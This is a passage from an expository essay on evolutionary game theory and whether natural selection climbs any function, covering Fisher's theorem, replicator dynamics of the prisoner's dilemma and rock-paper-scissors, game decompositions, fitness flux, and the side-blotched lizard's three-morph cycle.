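In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher had meant only the first part. For sexual organisms, Fisher's version uses the variance in fitness that comes from summing the average effects of each individual's alleles, and it holds those effects constant while allele frequencies change. On this reading the theorem is correct, but it implies nothing about the total change in mean fitness. Fisher attributed some of the remainder to a "deterioration of the environment", which, as Bourrat points out, can include changes that selection itself caused. According to Birch, Fisher never regarded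 the theorem as a maximisation principle.

The variance in fitness is never negative, so its total over time never falls. But that total need not be a function of the population's state, so it may not be a quantity that selection climbs. Baez proves that the variance in fitness equals the square of the population's speed in the Shahshahani metric, no matter how the fitnesses depend on the state. Positive variance therefore means that the population is moving, but it may be moving around a closed loop. The total would still rise with each lap, much as a taxi's odometer reading rises on laps round the block without showing how far the taxi is from its destination.

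### Two genes

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that Wright's picture can fail even with only two genes and a constant fitness for every genotype. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results from Moran's paper: mean fitness isn't a function of the allele frequencies alone, the states where a population comes to rest aren't generally peaks or other level points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

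Recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring, can lower mean fitness. In a simpler case than Moran's, organisms carry one copy of each of two genes, AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mixed types Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. A population of half AB and half ab has mean fitness 1. Under random mating, half the pairs consist of an AB and an ab, and if their offspring inherit the two genes independently, half of those offspring are mixed. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mixed, and its mean fitness is 0.875. But A and B each still have a frequency of one half, so a landscape of mean fitness over allele frequencies would need two heights at the same point.

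Drawing the landscape over the frequencies of the four types instead gives every state one height, but mean fitness still falls. Sexual organisms can't reproduce without passing on some new combination of genes, so any function that evolution increases in these species has to keep rising while recombination goes on. This requirement holds even if recombination, rather than selection, causes the fall in mean fitness. Moran's results show that mean fitness doesn't meet it, but they leave open whether some other function does.

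### A prisoner's dilemma

Natural selection can also lower mean fitness in an asexual population with only two types, if fitness depends on the frequency of each type. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Organisms meet at random, and each one's fitness is its average payoff.

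If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is 3x and a defector's is 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors are always ahead, by 1 + x. For two types the replicator equation becomes, in the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give, x(1 − x) times the difference in fitness, so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

and cooperators die out from any mixed population. Mean fitness is x × 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x², which falls all the way. The function V = −x − x²/2 meanwhile rises all the way.

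| Share of cooperators x | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | −1.305 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | −0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 | −0.105 |
| 0 (limit) | none left | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

At x = 0.9, the variance in fitness contributes +0.325 to the rate of change in mean fitness, because the fitter type is spreading. But as that type spreads, everyone meets fewer cooperators, which contributes −0.530, so mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.205.

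Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, shows that selection between two types always follows a gradient in the Shahshahani metric, and that the potential is the integral of the difference in their payoffs. In this game the difference is −1 − x, and its integral is V. V rises at the rate x(1 − x)(1 + x)², which is exactly the variance in fitness. Harper gives the general rule that a Shahshahani potential, where one exists, grows at the rate of the variance. So the running total of Fisher's never-negative part of the change in mean fitness does depend only on the state here, but it tracks V, not mean fitness.

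Selection can increase V without increasing mean fitness, because mean fitness includes benefits that go equally to all types, and these don't affect which types spread. Subtracting 5 from the payoff of everyone who meets a cooperator, for example, lowers the fitness of both types equally, so the population follows the same path at the same speed. The payoffs become −2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for both players otherwise, which makes the game a partnership game. (As growth rates, fitnesses can be negative.) Its mean fitness is 1 − 2x − x², or 1 + 2V, which rises from −1.61 at x = 0.9 to 1 as x approaches 0.

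Switching to relative fitness, the criterion that LessWrong's reference page attributes to evolution, doesn't help. If relative fitness is a type's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness, its mean across the population is always 1, so selection can't raise it.

With two types, one number describes the whole state, so some potential function had to exist. Three types provide a less trivial case. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems*, analyse a hypercycle, a ring of self-copying types in which each helps the next to replicate. With helping rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the population settles at frequencies of about 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39. Mean fitness peaks instead at about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. The peak is only slightly higher, about 0.101 against 0.098, but a population that starts there moves away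 from it, and its mean fitness falls. The 2017 paper on replicator systems notes that this process nevertheless has a strict Lyapunov function.

To show that selection does not consistently increase any function, one needs a case in which every candidate fails, such as cyclic dominance in which the population returns to its starting frequencies. But the functions that still increase when mean fitness does not are less attractive as goals. Biologists cared about mean fitness before anyone asked whether selection increases it, because it seemed to measure how well a population was doing. They had no such reason to care about V, and the share of defectors, 1 − x, rises just as reliably throughout the prisoner's dilemma.

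Bourrat tries to restore the link between selection and rising mean fitness by considering a global population made up of very many local ones, which differ in their conditions and seldom interact. A type's fitness, averaged over all these local populations, no longer depends on the frequencies of types in any one of them. Bourrat argues that this average is then nearly constant, and selection increases mean fitness when each type's fitness is constant.

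This works only if the mix of local conditions stays roughly constant during selection. If defectors are spreading in every local population at once, cooperators become rarer everywhere, and the global average falls with the local ones. Frequency dependence also cannot be dismissed as rare. Bourrat quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's view that many of the most obvious kinds of selection probably involve it, and lists disease, predation and competition for resources among the usual settings.

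### Birch's four maximisation claims

Textbooks of behavioural ecology often say that selection maximises fitness. Birch distinguishes four claims that this could express.

| | At equilibrium | In the direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a peak. | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness. |
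| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness. | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards such a state. |

Birch argues that none of these claims entails another. Every peak could be an equilibrium even if selection were bad at moving populations towards peaks, and a population could go uphill whenever it moved but stop before reaching a peak. The two claims about individual fitness are independent for the same reason.

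In the sickle-cell model, maximizing mean fitness does not maximize the share of individuals with the best genotype. Mean fitness is at a peak at the equilibrium, but with the fitnesses used above, only 32% of newborns there have the best genotype, Aa, while 64% lack protection against malaria and 4% have the disease. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, mean fitness rises from 0.75 to 0.84, but the share of newborns with the best genotype falls from 50% to 32%.

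In the prisoner's dilemma, selection can give each organism its best available trait without maximizing mean fitness. Once every organism defects, none could gain by cooperating, given what the others do. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. In this case, it is also the state with the lowest mean fitness.

Premise 1 in the argument about goals concerns the right-hand column, because climbing is about the direction of change. Evidence that organisms are well designed once evolution has settled down supports only the left-hand column. The biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" illustrates the limits of such evidence. It compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one, which is a Nash equilibrium. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a new mutation that protected against malaria without causing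 anaemia could spread. But as Birch observes, the theory gives no reason to expect populations to reach the final stop. Reaching it depends on whether the right mutations appear before the environment changes.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

In Okasha's terms, type 1 agential thinking treats organisms as agents, and type 2 treats selection itself as the agent. These types don't line up with the categories in Birch's table. Okasha accepts type 1 on the condition that the organism has unity of purpose. Wilson explains this as requiring that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Genes that spread at the expense of the organism carrying them, such as mitochondrial genes that make some plants male-sterile, weaken that unity.

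Okasha is much more critical of type 2 thinking. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, reports that Okasha considers it probably more harmful than useful, and agrees that it has too often led people to see selection as goal-directed. The philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2 thinking. Okasha bases part of his case on the mathematics of mean fitness. The models in which selection reliably produces better-adapted organisms all make restrictive assumptions, and he finds no theoretical justification for a general claim that selection maximises fitness. Biologists therefore have to find out case by case whether a particular trait is well adapted.

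The biologist Alan Grafen, who has spent about twenty years on what he calls the Formal Darwinism project, defends the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy, on which biologists may treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. The project's theorems link changes in gene frequency to the choices of an ideal maximiser. By one theorem, every organism has the best trait in a given set if and only if no gene frequency is expected to change and selection favours no trait in the set, and would not favour any absent one if it appeared. Grafen takes the links to support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". He has said that if they turned out to be too weak, Darwin would have been wrong.

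The sickle-cell model is an awkward case for Grafen's links between gene-frequency change and optimisation. Its gene frequencies can stay constant forever although most organisms lack the best trait. Under Grafen's conditions, this state is not an equilibrium, because selection still favours malarial resistance. A population made up entirely of Aa organisms does count as an equilibrium, even though its first offspring will include AA and aa, and selection will then start changing the frequencies. Grafen concedes that the links seem to contain "an element of evasion" here. Birch accepts that they hold under this special notion of equilibrium, but that leaves open whether populations tend to reach such states. Bourrat adds Okasha's complaint that the framework doesn't cover frequency-dependent selection.

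The biologist Andy Gardner defended the analogy in a reply to Okasha, *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019). He mainly argues that a scientific concept is justified by its usefulness, whether or not it is philosophically tidy. He also claims that, in Fisher's theorem, the organism is the agent and maximising its fitness is its agenda. Okasha replied, in a line Veit quotes, that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. This seems fair, because the theorem only equates part of the change in a population's mean fitness with a variance, and the equation holds even while the defectors are lowering mean fitness.

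Even if Grafen's project succeeded completely, it would support type 1 thinking, which treats organisms as maximisers, but not type 2, which treats selection as one. A population of defectors fits type 1 well, since each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. But mean fitness fell from 2.89 to 1 as selection produced this population, so the organisms' success as maximisers is no evidence that selection was maximising anything.

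## Rock-paper-scissors selection and the cyclic part of a game

Premise 2 of Fowler's argument is that selection with cyclic dominance does not climb any function. Whether this is true depends on the payoffs, and with three types we can check it in a few lines of algebra.

### The product of the three frequencies

Suppose that type 1 beats type 2, type 2 beats type 3 and type 3 beats type 1. Organisms meet at random. The winner of an encounter gains a, the loser loses b, and two organisms of the same type get 0, where a and b are both positive. If the types have frequencies x₁, x₂ and x₃, their average payoffs are

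f₁ = ax₂ − bx₃

f₂ = ax₃ − bx₁

f₃ = ax₁ − bx₂

Every encounter between different types has one winner and one loser, so each pair of types contributes to mean fitness once with a and once with −b. Mean fitness is therefore

f̄ = (a − b)S, where S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁

Now consider the product of the frequencies, P = x₁x₂x₃. It peaks at 1/27 when the types are equally common, a state I'll label the centre, and it is zero if any type is missing. The logarithm of P is the sum of the logarithms of the three frequencies. By the replicator equation, the logarithm of xᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄, so

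d(ln P)/dt = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 3f̄

Each frequency appears in the three payoffs once with a and once with −b. Since the frequencies add up to one, the payoffs add up to a − b, and

d(ln P)/dt = (a − b)(1 − 3S)

The second bracket is never negative. Squaring x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 gives x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2S = 1, and therefore

1 − 3S = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − S = ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²]

This is a sum of squares, and it is zero only at the centre. Elsewhere, as long as all three types are present, whether P rises, falls or stays the same depends only on the sign of a − b.

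### Three outcomes

If a is greater than b, P rises as the population spirals in to the centre. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, calculates how fast the population circles and how fast it closes in. For a = 1.1 and b = 1, the formulas give laps of about 10.4 units of time near the centre, each ending at about 84% of its starting distance from it. P is a strict Lyapunov function here for populations with all three types. But because the path spirals into the centre, the eigenvalues there are not real, so by the argument about the simple spiral, no smooth metric that covers the centre can make any function a potential.

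If a equals b, one organism's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and mean fitness is always zero. P is then conserved. The states with a given value of P between 0 and 1/27 form a closed loop round the centre with no rest point on it, so the population goes round that loop forever. The proof that nothing can rise all the way round a closed loop now applies in full. A function that never falls must be constant along each loop, so the game fails even the weakest version of premise 1 while all three types are present.

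If a is less than b, P falls towards zero. Each type in turn almost takes over the population and then almost disappears, coming closer to extinction with each lap. The path approaches a heteroclinic cycle, a circuit of rest points joined by paths. Here the rest points are the three states in which the whole population is of one type.

The population also spends longer and longer near each of them. Suppose it consists almost entirely of type 1 for a time T. During this time type 2, which loses to type 1, shrinks at the rate b. When type 3 takes over, type 2 starts to grow back at the rate a, so it needs a time of about bT/a to displace type 3. If a = 1 and b = 1.1, each stay lasts about 10% longer than the one before. No type dies out completely in this idealised model, but in a finite population, as Mobilia points out, chance soon eliminates two of the three.

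Even this process has a strict Lyapunov function. Since P falls all the way, 1/P rises all the way.

Selection favours rare types when a is greater than b, and common types when a is less than b. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect the path, so what matters is how a tie compares with the average of a win and a loss. When a is greater than b, a tie gives less than that average. Members of a common type mostly meet each other and tie, so they do badly, which favours rare types much as it did among the orchids. When a is less than b, a tie gives more than the average, and the common type's advantage moves the population further out.

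### A population whose mean fitness falls while P rises

Take a = 1.1 and b = 1, and suppose that the three types have frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Type | Frequency | Fitness | Rate of change of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | +0.122 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.155 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.36 | +0.033 |

S is 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.27, so mean fitness is 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027. Type 2 is collapsing, which lowers S at a rate of about 0.030 and mean fitness at a rate of about 0.003. But ln P rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.019, so P, which is 0.018, is growing by 1.9% per unit of time. P will keep growing until the population reaches the centre, where mean fitness is 0.033. Someone who tracked only mean fitness would see it fall for a while on the way there and might conclude that selection was not increasing any quantity.

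Cyclic dominance alone therefore does not determine whether a strict Lyapunov function exists. Type 1 beats type 2, type 2 beats type 3 and type 3 beats type 1 in all three cases, yet two of them have such a function. The exception requires a and b to be exactly equal, which is unlikely in any real population.

Fowler could reply that premise 1 should require a potential. None of the three cases has a potential that covers the centre, because the population circles that state in each case. This reply defends premise 2, but it is still open to the earlier objection that a strict Lyapunov function already orders the states.

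A better reply is that P is a poor candidate for a goal. If b rises from 1 to 1.2 while a stays at 1.1, selection switches from increasing P to decreasing it, although every type still beats the same rival. A defender of evolutionary goals would have to say that this small change in payoffs reversed the goal. This strange result is an objection to P, but it doesn't establish premise 2, which is that there is no such function at all.

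### What mutation or a fourth type changes

A closed path is isolated if no other closed path lies right next to it. The loops of the zero-sum game are not isolated, because each has others just inside and outside it. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Christopher Zeeman proved in 1980 that no three-type replicator system with a fixed table of payoffs has an isolated limit cycle. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) explains that rock-paper-scissors populations outside the balanced case go either to the centre or towards the heteroclinic cycle.

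The zero-sum loops are also fragile. If a chance event shifts the frequencies, the population moves to a different loop and has no tendency to return to the original one.

Mutation can produce a more robust cycle. Mobilia lets each type mutate into each of the other two at a rate μ, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −ε for a loss. If ε is greater than 1, selection alone drives the population away from equal frequencies, while mutation replenishes the rare types and pushes it back. When μ is below the critical rate (ε − 1)/18, the two effects balance on a limit cycle that attracts populations from inside and outside. With ε = 1.225, the critical rate is 0.0125. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the frequencies settle into regular oscillations around one third, with a period of about 10. At 0.02, the oscillations die away and all three types become equally common.

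Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, found that stable limit cycles do not require such symmetrical mutations. Mutation along a single pathway, such as rock into paper, is enough to produce them, even with arbitrarily small mutation rates and arbitrarily small departures from the zero-sum game. They proved this for every pattern with a single pathway and for all patterns that keep the equal mixture as a rest point, but left open whether it holds for every pattern.

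These cycles are a better example for Fowler than the zero-sum game because they persist when the payoffs change slightly. As expected from Conley's theorem, a function can rise as the population approaches such a cycle but cannot keep rising once the population is on it. Premise 1 therefore rules out a goal here only if the premise requires the function to keep rising for as long as the population keeps changing.

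With a fourth type, isolated limit cycles can occur without mutation. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) reports limit cycles and chaos in simulations of replicator systems with four or more types, for particular payoffs. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls a complete classification of the dynamics with more than three types "rather hopeless".

For zero-sum games with four types, however, the picture is complete whenever all the types persist. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, proved that every population that starts with all four types, and isn't already at rest, then follows a closed loop. Each loop lies where the level surfaces of two conserved quantities cross. All four types persist only if some of them dominate each other in a ring and the payoffs satisfy

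a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0

where aᵢⱼ is what type i gets from meeting type j. A small change in one payoff usually breaks this equation. There is then no rest point with all four types present. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proved that a zero-sum population without such a rest point always moves towards the loss of at least one type. A ring of dominance among four types is thus no guarantee that the population will keep cycling through all of them.

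### How to split a game into parts

The rock-paper-scissors payoffs are the sum of two simpler games. The first is a zero-sum game in which a win gives (a + b)/2 and a loss gives −(a + b)/2. The second is a partnership game, because both organisms receive the same payoff, (a − b)/2, whenever different types meet. Adding the two gives a for a win, −b for a loss and 0 for a tie.

With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the zero-sum part has stakes of 1.05 and the partnership part has a payoff of only 0.05. At the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the partnership part raises mean fitness at a rate of 0.00016, while the zero-sum part lowers it at a rate of 0.00315. But the zero-sum part has no effect on P, so the whole rise in ln P comes from the partnership part. This is why such a small component determines where the population ends up.

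*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that every game with finitely many players and choices can be split in this way. The method starts with a list of every combination of the players' choices. Two combinations are neighbours if they differ in only one player's choice, and the step from one to the other is measured by how much that player gains by switching. These gains correspond to the arrows on a map.

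In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the other player then gains 1 by defecting too. If mutual cooperation is given the value 0, a single defection 2 and mutual defection 3, each gain is the difference between two of these values. The game is therefore a potential game, meaning that whenever one player changes strategy alone, the change in a single function equals that player's gain.

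Matching pennies has no potential function. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Whoever loses can gain 2 pennies by switching, which makes the other player the loser. After four such switches, both coins are back where they began. The gains add up to 8, but the changes in any function around a closed loop add up to zero.

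Matching pennies and zero-sum rock-paper-scissors are harmonic games. In a harmonic game, the total gain from switches into any combination of strategies equals the total gain from switches out of it, so the incentives only circulate.

A third component, which Candogan and colleagues call non-strategic, consists of payments that depend only on what the other players do, so it doesn't affect anyone's gains from switching strategies. Subtracting 5 from everyone who meets a cooperator, as we did earlier, changed only this component of the prisoner's dilemma, which is why it didn't alter the path of selection. Candogan and colleagues show more generally that adjusting this component can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

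A least-squares fit gives the potential part of the game. It assigns each combination of choices a value so that the differences between neighbouring combinations match the players' gains as closely as possible. The remainder is the harmonic part. If the match is exact, the remainder is zero and the game is a potential game.

Candogan and colleagues illustrate the split with three drivers who each choose one of two roads. The first driver wants to avoid the other two, who don't care where the first driver goes. Of those two, one wants to share a road with the other, who wants to be apart. Their conflict is a form of matching pennies and is entirely harmonic. The first driver's wish to avoid the others is half potential and half harmonic, so a harmonic part can appear even when no driver is chasing another. This one-sided wish is the sum of two games with preferences half as strong. In the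 potential game, both sides want to be apart, and in the harmonic game, the first driver wants to be apart while the other side wants to be together.

Every potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, because no player can gain by switching away from the combination of strategies with the highest potential. Harmonic games generally have no such equilibrium, but they always have one in which every player chooses among their strategies with equal probability.

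### Recurrence in harmonic games

Suppose each player in a game adjusts the probabilities of their choices by the replicator equation, as if each player were a separate population. In a potential game, this process increases the potential. In harmonic games, Legacci and colleagues showed in 2024 that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Before then, the outcome for harmonic games was known only in special cases.

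The proof uses the volume of a small cloud of starting states that all move by the replicator equation. In a potential game, the cloud can shrink as its states gather at an equilibrium. Legacci and colleagues proved that a game is harmonic exactly when the cloud keeps its volume, as measured by the Shahshahani metric. Because the set of all possible states has a finite volume, a cloud that never shrinks can't keep moving into new space forever, so some of its states must return to where the cloud began. Applying this to smaller and smaller clouds gives recurrence. Legacci and colleagues also found that every harmonic game has a conserved quantity, like P in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

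Under recurrence, a continuous function that never falls cannot rise either, even if no path returns exactly to its starting state. Suppose that such a function rises by, say, 0.1 soon after a path leaves its starting state. When the path comes back very close to that state, the function should be close to its old value, but it must also be at least 0.1 higher, which is a contradiction. The function must therefore stay constant along almost every path, and by continuity along every path. So in harmonic games, premise 2 is true on every version of premise 1, provided that the function is continuous.

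Boone and Piliouras had proved a similar result for zero-sum games within a single population, where the paths are recurrent if and only if some equilibrium includes all the types. Neither result covers the other, because neither class of games, zero-sum or harmonic, contains the other. Legacci and colleagues nonetheless regard both classes as forms of conflict between the players' aims.

### Measuring the cyclic share

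Most games are neither purely potential nor purely harmonic. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure where a game falls between these extremes. They take the size of each part to be the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all the possible switches, and define

potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part)

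Potential games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, score 1, and harmonic games, such as matching pennies, score 0. The battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, scores 0.94. The Shapley game, a three-choice game known for its cycles, scores 0.36.

For rock-paper-scissors, the formula for potentialness reduces to |a − b| / (|a − b| + √3(a + b)). With a = 1.1 and b = 1 this is about 0.03, so the game is almost entirely cyclic, but a single population under selection still settles at the centre. Swapping a and b makes the population move outwards but leaves the score unchanged, because potentialness measures the size of the potential part and not its direction.

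The score is more informative about separate players who learn against each other, the case Bichler and colleagues study. *Evolutionary games on graphs* cites a proof that the replicator equation for two populations has no attractor at which several types coexist in both. If two populations play rock-paper-scissors against each other with a = 1.1 and b = 1, any difference between their frequencies near the centre tends to grow, and they don't settle there. With the same payoffs, a process can therefore have a Lyapunov function that leads it to the centre when one population plays against itself, and lack one when two populations play against each other.

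Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each of several game sizes, defined by the numbers of players and choices, and drew every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. Larger games had lower potentialness on average, with less variation between games. The players then learned by online mirror descent, a step-by-step method related to the replicator equation that shifts probability towards choices with higher payoffs. A run counted as successful if, within 2,000 steps, it reached a point where no player could improve their payoff by more than about one part in a hundred million.

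Learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. The comparison included only games with at least one strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who switched strategy alone would do worse. Learning rules of this type can converge only to such equilibria, and high potentialness also makes a game more likely to have one. The pattern held when each game was started from 25 random states instead of completely random play, but games with similar potentialness still differed widely in how often learning converged.

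In a more controlled test, Bichler and colleagues split several auctions and contests into their potential and cyclic parts, recombined the parts in different proportions, and ran learning on each version from 100 random starting states. In every game, learning converged above a threshold of potentialness, which coincided with the appearance of a strict equilibrium. The threshold differed between games, so no single potentialness score separates games that converge from those that don't.

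The all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest wins, had the lowest score and the highest threshold. Its incentives are cyclic, because each bidder wants to bid slightly more than the other until the price is so high that bidding nothing is better, and then a small bid can win again. When bidders didn't know how much the prize was worth to each other, potentialness rose, and with enough possible valuations the auction had an equilibrium in which bidders didn't randomise. In ordinary auctions, charging winners the second-highest bid instead of their own left the harmonic part exactly the same.

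These experiments make it hard to treat having a potential as an all-or-nothing property of adaptive processes. A game can be 90% potential and still have incentives that circulate. But the score cannot replace the search for a Lyapunov function, because a process either has one or doesn't, and rock-paper-scissors with a score of 0.03 may have one. Researchers have made a similar split for neural networks that train against each other, and the same caution applies.

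### Fitness flux

We can measure how much selection has taken place even when selection does not climb a potential function. *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution* (Mustonen and Lässig, 2010) defines a population's fitness flux as the sum, over all types, of each type's selective advantage multiplied by the rate at which its frequency changes. The cumulative flux is the total over a period of the population's history. It rises when fitter types spread and falls when they decline, whatever caused the change.

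If the selective advantages are the slopes of a fixed landscape, the cumulative flux is the difference in height between the start and the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, the landscape is V rather than mean fitness, so a fall in the share of cooperators from 0.9 to 0 gives a cumulative flux of 1.305.

Mustonen and Lässig use rock-paper-scissors as their example of selection without a landscape. In the zero-sum game with a = b = 1, a population can follow a loop very close to the edges, so that each type in turn almost takes over. While type 1 displaces type 2, its advantage is x₂ + x₁, or about 1, and its frequency rises from about 0 to about 1, so the takeover adds about 1 to the flux. After three takeovers, the population is back where it started and the flux is about 3. On smaller loops, the flux is six times the area enclosed on a graph of x₁ against x₂. If there were a landscape, the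 flux around any closed loop would be zero.

When selection alone changes the frequencies, the flux accumulates at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. Mustonen and Lässig extend this to populations with mutation, with selection that varies over time, and with genetic drift, the random changes in frequency that occur in any finite population. A single population's flux can then fall, since a harmful mutation can spread by luck. The average over many populations obeys

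N⟨Φ⟩ ≥ ΔH

where N is the population size, ⟨Φ⟩ is the average cumulative flux, and ΔH is the change in how far the distribution of populations differs from what mutation and drift alone would produce. If that distribution is steady, ΔH is zero and the average flux can't be negative. It is zero only at an equilibrium where every change is as common as its reverse. Otherwise it grows at a constant rate, as *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) also finds for traits whose best value keeps shifting. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the result has the further advantage over Fisher's theorem that it holds when selection is weak enough for drift to rival it.

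Mustonen and Lässig simulated populations in which selection on each of twelve genes changed direction at random. Average fitness stayed level, but average flux rose steadily because the populations kept replacing variants that had become harmful. In another simulation, a population shrank to half its size and later recovered. Average flux was negative during the decline, but the positive flux during the recovery was larger. They cite genomic estimates for fruit flies of about 10 units of flux, scaled by population size, per genetic substitution. They call the increase of cumulative flux "an almost universal evolutionary principle".

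The fitness flux can reveal adaptation that doesn't show up in measurements of the state. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* applies it to antibodies and the viruses they attack. The average strength with which antibodies bind to a virus can stay constant either because neither side is under selection or because both are adapting quickly and cancelling out each other's gains. The fitness flux of each population distinguishes these cases.

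Like the running total of the variance in fitness, the cumulative flux isn't in general a function of the population's state, so it can't be the quantity that premise 1 requires. Reversing the payoffs, so that type 2 beat type 1, type 3 beat type 2 and type 1 beat type 3, would make the population cycle in the opposite direction, but the cumulative flux would rise just as fast.

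## Cycles observed in lizards, bacteria and yeast

A model cycles whenever it has the right payoffs, but to find a cycle in nature, biologists have to watch a population until the frequencies of its types return to earlier values, which takes years for most animals. The best-known case is Fowler's example, the side-blotched lizard of western North America.

### Three kinds of male

Orange-throated males are the most aggressive. They hold large territories and guard as many as six females, according to The New York Times (2026). Blue-throated males keep one or two females on a small territory, and blue neighbours help each other against orange intruders. Yellow-throated males hold no territory. They look and behave like females and mate in secret on other males' land, which works best on orange males' territories because these are too large for their owners to watch completely.

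Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed marked lizards from 1990 to 1995 around a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County, California. In their 1996 paper, which Hilbe reprints in part, they estimated a male's fitness from the number of females whose home ranges overlapped his. A female counted fully if no other male was on her range, and partially if he shared her with others. Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995.

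The effects of neighbours fitted this order. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females a blue male had sole access to by 0.11 on average, and increased the number a yellow male shared by 0.54. Each yellow neighbour increased the number a blue male shared by 0.25. When Sinervo and Lively put payoffs estimated from the field into a model, the model oscillated.

This is good evidence of cyclic dominance but weaker evidence of a lasting cycle. The lizards mature in a year, so the one observed cycle, from blue back to blue, took about four generations. A single cycle isn't enough to determine whether later cycles would stay the same size, shrink or grow. Also, no colour had a clear fitness advantage in 1992 or 1993, when the population was changing from orange to yellow.

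Counting females on a territory is also a poor way to measure the success of males that mate in secret, so Zamudio and Sinervo tested which males had fathered the offspring. *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (Wells, 2000) reports that they found each strategy had strengths against one rival and weaknesses against the other. Blue males lost less paternity to rivals because they guarded their mates, and yellow males had most of their offspring with females that already had a partner.

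In *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006) described the lizards' siring success as "nearly consistent" with cyclic dominance.

### The genes behind the colours

For decades biologists modelled the lizards' colours as the product of a single gene with three alleles, one for each colour. Nobody could check this with breeding experiments, because males don't develop their colours in captivity. Some researchers suspected that the colours were responses to the environment instead.

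Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, settled much of the dispute by comparing the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males from one population. The genomes differed strongly in only one place, a stretch of DNA that regulates a gene called SPR. This gene helps to make an orange pigment as well as dopamine, adrenaline and other chemicals that affect behaviour, so one region might account for both the colour and the aggression.

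The region comes in two versions, O and B, and each lizard carries two copies. Corl and colleagues determined which versions the 89 males and 20 yellow males carried. Most yellow males have a pale blue patch at the base of the throat, and the table lists these separately from males that are yellow all over.

| Throat colour | BB | OB | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Blue | 9 | 33 | 3 |
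| Yellow with a blue patch | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| All yellow | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every orange male had two O copies, and all but three of the blue males had at least one B. Those three may reflect recording errors, since every blue male with a photograph on file had a B. Sixteen of the 20 yellow males also had a B. In 23 years of field records, 77% of yellow males had the blue patch, so Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91% of all yellow males carry a B. The four all-yellow males without a B were smaller than other males and may have been yellow only temporarily, before changing to another colour.

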